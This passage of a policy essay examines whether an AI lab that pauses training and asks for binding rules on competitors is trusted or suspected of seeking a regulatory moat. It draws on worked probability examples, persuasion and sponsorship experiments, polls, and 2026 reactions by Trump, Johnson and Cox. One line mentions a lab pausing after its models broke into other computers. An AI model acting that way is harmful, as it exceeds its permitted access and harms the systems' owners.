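If Anthropic had never disclosed that pause, nobody could have included it in a comparison. The known cases are the ones companies chose to announce, and a company is more likely to announce restraint when it expects some benefit, so these cases probably make restraint look more like publicity than it usually is. A pause that stays secret can't provoke suspicion or earn trust.

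The known cases also differ in many ways besides the request. OpenAI had no product to protect in 2019, while Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion in June 2026. The critics in 2020 were civil rights campaigners who wanted a ban, while those in June 2026 included industry analysts who advise businesses. The companies' sacrifices ranged from nothing, in Anthropic's June statement, to IBM's exit from a market. Reporters also choose whom to interview, so two sceptical analysts in one article may not represent wider opinion.

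Companies choose whether to demand binding rules, which further biases the comparison. A lab with a poor reputation may keep quiet because it expects people to attack any proposal it makes. Its pause would then attract suspicion because of that reputation, and silence would look less effective at avoiding suspicion than it is. A trusted lab might feel freer to ask for rules, which would make asking look safer than it is.

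A fair test would need two similar labs that paused at the same time, for the same length of time and on equally good evidence, with only one demanding rules for its competitors. Neither lab could have made such demands before. The same people would have to judge both labs and say separately whether they believed in the danger, why they thought each lab had paused, and whether they supported the rule. A single question about trust would not separate suspicion of hype from suspicion of a moat.

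Real companies will never provide this, but a researcher could imitate part of it by giving randomly chosen groups of people the same description of a pause and changing only what the lab asks for. Some groups would read that the lab asked for nothing, others that it wanted outside testing or licences. The researcher should also vary the length of the pause, since a demand might matter less after a lab has paused for a year than after it has paused for two weeks. The study should also vary whom the rule binds, because the 2020 cases suggest that people react differently to a law that binds customers than to one that binds competitors.

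## What polls and experiments show about how such requests are judged

The known pauses differ in too many ways to show how much suspicion a demand for rules adds. Simple arithmetic can show how much suspicion the demand should add, and psychologists, political scientists and pollsters have tested parts of how people actually react. Most of the experiments did not involve AI companies, so their results apply only partly to a lab's pause.

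### What an observer should infer from a demand

Suppose that labs pause either because they fear their own models (sincere labs) or because they hope to burden their competitors (moat-seeking labs). Suppose also that sincere labs demand rules on their competitors 60% of the time when they pause, and moat-seeking labs 90% of the time. These rates are invented for illustration.

An observer with no prior opinion can picture 200 pausing labs, 100 that want a moat and 100 that don't. Of these, 150 demand binding rules, and 90 of the 150 want a moat, so an observer who hears the demand should be 60% sure that the lab wants a moat. Only 10 of the 50 labs that make no demand want a moat, so the observer's suspicion should fall to 20% when a lab doesn't ask for rules.

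An observer who starts out 90% sure that the lab wants a moat should become 93% sure if the lab demands binding rules and 69% sure if it doesn't.

The demand therefore makes a difference of 40 percentage points with an undecided audience, enough to decide whether people think the lab is probably cynical or probably sincere. With a hostile audience, the demand does almost no further damage, and leaving it out doesn't persuade them, because a critic who puts the chance at 69% still thinks the lab probably wants a moat. A lab that drops its demand to satisfy its fiercest critics gives up its best chance of a law and only slightly reduces their suspicion.

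To win over the hostile observer, the lab would also need other evidence. Suppose a sincere lab is three times as likely as a moat-seeking one to stop training for a year. A year-long pause would then lower the hostile observer's suspicion to about 43% if the lab demands nothing, but only to about 82% if it also demands binding rules.

All of this depends on the assumed rates. The next table shows how an undecided observer should react under different ones.

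| Sincere labs that make the demand | Moat-seeking labs that make the demand | Suspicion after a demand | Suspicion after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| 85% | 95% | 53% | 25% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 40% | 80% |

In the second row, nearly every lab demands binding rules, so observers learn little about a lab's motive when it does. Anthropic is roughly in this position, because it has asked for regulation for years and would probably ask again whatever its motive. Observers would learn more from the same demand by a lab that had never made it before.

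In the last row, a lab that wants a moat is more likely to keep quiet than a sincere one, so demanding binding rules is a sign of sincerity. This could be true, since OpenAI turned against licensing in 2025, when it had more to protect. A company can also keep quiet because it hopes some visible restraint will persuade legislators not to regulate it.

The rates would also change if labs noticed how people judged them. Once silence earned trust, a lab seeking a moat would have a reason to pause quietly and lobby later, so silence would gradually stop being good evidence. The calculation also leaves out labs with both motives.

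### Speakers who argue against their own interest

People find a speaker more persuasive when he argues against his own interest. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people arguments about law enforcement attributed to either a prosecutor or a criminal. The criminal had little effect when he argued for weaker enforcement but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger enforcement. Rozenberg Quarterly cites this result to show how a lack of self-interest creates trust.

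Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken worked out in 1978 why this happens, using a story about pollution in a small town in the American West. The town's main employer could overhaul its waste disposal, which might ruin it financially, or change gradually, which might pollute the river for good. Wood describes the design in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978). Everyone read a speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who argued for protecting the river. Some people learned that he had worked with industry, and others that he had worked with environmentalists. In a separate variation, his audience was either company workers or a mix of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

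The researchers distinguished two kinds of bias. Knowledge bias means that a speaker's background may have distorted his view of the facts. Reporting bias means that he may see the facts clearly but say what suits the occasion. People thought the lawyer was sincere but wrong-headed when he said what his background predicted, and insincere when he said what his audience wanted to hear. In both cases he was less persuasive than a lawyer who went against expectations.

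People who suspect a lab of wanting a moat are accusing it of reporting bias, because they assume it talks about danger when its real concern is market share. A costly pause is a good answer to that, but not to the charge of knowledge bias, which is that the lab's sincere beliefs are skewed. Someone who thinks that Anthropic's staff have spent years frightening one another can accept that the pause is sincere and still see no reason for a law. Zuckerberg's complaint that rival labs were full of doom was partly a charge of knowledge bias. Only evidence from people outside the lab can answer that charge, which is an argument for combining a pause with independent testing.

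The finding about audiences also helps explain some of the reactions to Altman and Amodei. Altman told senators what they hoped to hear in both 2023 and 2025, and going by the experiment, people watching would discount what he said. In September 2026 Amodei asked for a slowdown from an administration that had publicly resisted regulating AI. That should have made him more believable to people who saw the administration as his audience. People who thought he was addressing worried voters, or investors before a stock market debut, would have found him less believable.

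Other studies of the effect have had mixed results. Wood lists nine in which speakers who defied expectations generally seemed more honest, expert and impartial and changed more minds. She also cites a 1968 experiment in which a speaker who took the expected side lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker about whom the audience had no expectations. In another experiment, the predicted effects did not appear. Wood thought that researchers may sometimes have failed to make audiences expect a particular position.

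That is a serious problem for a lab, because it is much less obvious what an AI company wants from a licensing law than what a criminal wants from the courts. In 2023 Senator Durbin treated the request for regulation as remarkable because he assumed that companies don't want to be regulated. Anyone who has heard the moat argument assumes otherwise and would expect the same request. To benefit from arguing against its interest, a lab has to ask for something that even its critics agree would hurt it, and stricter liability for its own models is a better candidate than a licence.

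The effect may also fail with a hostile audience. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken wrote their story so that readers would start out neutral, so those readers were more like undecided observers than hostile ones. Wood suggested that people who find a position unacceptable may refuse to believe that the facts led the speaker to it, and may look for a bias whichever side he takes. If so, an opponent of AI regulation might find another motive for a costly pause, as some did when they called OpenAI's pauses publicity.

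### Firms that admit what they gain

A lab that demands binding rules still has to decide how to talk about its own interest in them. In 2003, the marketing professors Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier studied a similar choice facing companies that support good causes through sponsorship, volunteering or a donation from each sale. Coppock (2003), summarising their advice in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, wrote that when a firm benefits, its "best strategy may be to come right out and say so".

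Forehand and Grier's experiment varied how obvious a company's benefit was and what motive the company stated. People thought worst of the company when its benefit was obvious but it claimed to be acting purely for the public. Acknowledging the benefit could prevent this damage to its image, which was greatest among people who had considered the company's motives before judging it.

An AI lab that asks for binding rules is close to the worst case. Sacks, Karpf and many others have made the possible benefit to the lab obvious, and almost everyone who comments on such a request starts by asking why the lab made it. Such a lab should probably not claim that it has nothing to gain. Amodei nearly did so in August 2026, when he defended Anthropic's proposals as a handicap for frontier companies. He did better in September, when he acknowledged that developers would not lose their commercial advantage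 under coordinated pacing.

But the comparison with a charity campaign is limited, because a donation scheme that also sells more soap leaves nobody worse off. If a law would help a lab by hurting smaller competitors, admitting that doesn't make it acceptable. The lab would also have to change the proposal, for instance by adding an exemption threshold that rises as the frontier moves. Forehand and Grier also measured what people thought of the company, not whether they would support a law it had proposed.

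### Whether restraint weakens the demand for a law

A lab that pauses without asking for binding rules may weaken political support for them, even though the experiments on trust make silence look attractive. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested whether companies can head off regulation by restraining themselves. In their experiments, they described voluntary programmes in which companies agreed to limit their environmental harm to voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

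If people react to AI labs in the same way, a pause without a demand for rules could make a law less likely, because legislators would see a company dealing with the problem and turn to something else. A cynical lab would welcome that, but a sincere lab that thinks one company's restraint leaves most of the danger in place would have given up months of training and weakened the case for the rules it believes in. It could partly avoid weakening that case by saying, when it pauses, that its own restraint is not enough.

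A single lab's pause should have a weaker effect than the industry-wide programmes in the study. The White House accord of September 29 is more like those programmes, because nearly all the leading American developers signed it. A company that voluntarily cuts its emissions reassures people about the danger, but a lab that stops training because its models broke into someone else's computers may alarm them. That alarm could increase support for a law by more than the lab's restraint reduces it, and an experiment on environmental programmes can't show which effect would be larger.

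Survey evidence on trust gives the same worry some support. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI, while people who trusted the government more tended to favour them. A lab that earned trust by pausing might therefore weaken support for a law among the people it won over. But this is only a correlation. People may trust AI companies because they dislike regulation in general, in which case a pause would not change their support for a law.

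### A choice between governments and technology firms

Karpf and others objected to labs writing their own rules, and a large experiment measured how much ordinary people care about something similar. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults, at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of made-up proposals whose features vary at random, which lets researchers work out how much each feature affects the choice.

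Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, left regulation to either governments or technology firms, and worked either nationally or internationally. People judged proposals for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare after reading a balanced account of the benefits and risks in each.

Safety mattered most to people. They chose proposals that put it first roughly 56% of the time, against 44% for proposals that put innovation first, a gap of 12 percentage points. They preferred governments to firms by only around 3 points. Even the less popular options got ratings above the scale's midpoint, so most people preferred a rule they liked less to no rule at all.

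Preferences also varied by country. Respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and China preferred government authority, Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. Across all the countries combined, respondents had no clear preference between the two for AI in the workplace. Those with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred government more strongly than others, but cared somewhat less about putting safety first. Legislators and their staff mostly belong to that group, so the labs' role in drafting a law may bother them more than it bothers voters.

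This is mildly encouraging for a pausing lab. If people care about four times as much about a rule's purpose as about who runs it, a lab's involvement need not ruin a proposal that is plainly about safety. But Lundgren and Tallberg tested who would run the regulation, not who had asked for it. Amodei wants the government to regulate, which is the more popular option, and the experiment doesn't measure how much support his proposal would lose because it came from Anthropic. The respondents also didn't know of any company that stood to profit from a proposal, and the suspicion that a lab wants a moat depends on knowing that.

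Trust in technology firms made no significant difference to whether people in the seven countries thought AI needed regulation. That fits poorly with the American result from 2023, but the questions were different, since someone can agree that AI "requires regulation" without wanting it slowed down or banned.

### What the autumn polls asked

In the autumn of 2026, American opinion on the pace of AI was closer to Amodei's view than to the President's. In a poll published on October 8, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, according to the Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control.

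CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That preference fits pacing better than a halt, although most respondents had probably never considered the difference between delaying a training run and withholding a model.

Neither result measures trust in the labs. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may believe Amodei, or may think he is helping to drive it too fast and now wants the government to protect his lead. The polls therefore support the claim that voters would accept a slowdown, but they can't show whether a lab's call for one made voters more or less willing.

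*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a third poll, which dealt more directly with who should decide. In a sample of 1,502 registered voters, Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. The poll was commissioned by an organisation launched by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had worked to defeat when he ran for Congress in New York, and few people will side with billionaires against the public when offered those two choices. The result still suggests that a lab's chief executive is a poor spokesman for a law, even a popular one.

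AI also came last among 13 issues these voters said they cared about, so a legislator who ignored a lab's request in September would not have expected to lose many votes over it. Broad support for slowing down in a poll has less political effect if people don't vote on the issue.

### How officials answered in September

The response to Amodei's September essay gives a rough test of whether suspicion of a moat decides policy. Within a day, President Trump and Speaker Johnson had both declined to back a government slowdown, giving competition with China as a main reason. Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he allowed that "we can put guardrails" but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who he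 said were bringing up things that would not happen.

Johnson was less dismissive. He wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" but feared losing America's edge over China, which he called a national security threat. He also wanted to "resist Congress jumping in and imposing some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). Two days later he put the responsibility on the companies, saying, "If they want to slow it down, they should" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

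On September 14 Trump went further and wrote that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. He thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety* reported this alongside an open letter that Governor Cox published the same day. Cox wanted Congress to require companies to report safety incidents, protect employees who raise concerns, provide for independent evaluations of the most advanced models and block sales of key components to China. Like Johnson, he ruled out a moratorium.

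Cox evidently took the labs' warnings as sincere and treated their staff as experts rather than interested parties. He said that "the people that know the most about this are the most concerned right now". Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, also cited the executives' statements, saying that Congress should act to slow development, "as the CEOs have recently acknowledged". For these two politicians, a request from the industry strengthened the case for action.

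The moat reading had influence in Washington, since Sacks advised the President. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, wrote that Trump and his allies considered the concerns "overblown or self-serving". But the argument about China does not depend on the moat reading. A president who thinks that whoever wins AI wins has a reason to reject a slowdown even if every lab asking for one is sincere.

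Trump and Johnson would probably have refused a binding law even without the suspicion that Anthropic wanted a moat. If Amodei had paused Anthropic's training in September and asked for nothing, Trump's objection would still have applied, because a lone pause by a leading American lab also gives China time. Johnson would not have objected to such a pause, since he had already said that the companies were free to slow down. Neither man gave any sign that a request from someone with less to gain would have changed his mind about a law.

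Trump and Johnson may have cited China to hide less respectable reasons, such as deference to the industry or support for data centres. The polls are slight evidence against this. Just under half of Americans told the Associated Press and its polling partner that competing with China was a highly important goal for AI policy, far fewer than said so about human control. If the two men had only wanted a popular reason to refuse, an attack on self-serving billionaires might have worked better. But Republicans care more than Democrats about competing with China, and both men were speaking to Republican voters before an election.

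Congress had other reasons for doing little. In *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), remarks made at the White House on September 29, House Speaker Mike Johnson listed a House task force and a Senate working group that had both published proposals in 2024. He said that agreement had been "elusive" and that much of their work was already obsolete. Slow committee work and rapidly changing technology would delay a bill whether or not anyone suspected the company behind it.

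The companies left that meeting with the voluntary accord, which was much closer to a narrow request for testing than to the slowdown Amodei had asked for. This outcome fits the idea that officials worried about China will accept checks that take little time but refuse limits on speed. It is weaker evidence about trust, because the companies could have signed the same document even if everyone in the room had thought they wanted a moat.

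A lab that wants binding rules from officials like these would do better to address the China problem than to try to prove that its motives are pure. Cox's letter helped on both counts, since it paired duties for American labs with limits on what China could buy, and it came from a governor with no model to sell. Gehrke (2026), in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*, noted that other Republican governors had joined Democratic ones in urging the federal government to act. Suspicion of the labs is likely to matter more with legislators who are undecided about China, because a lab's motive may still change their decision, as it may for the undecided observer in the calculation.
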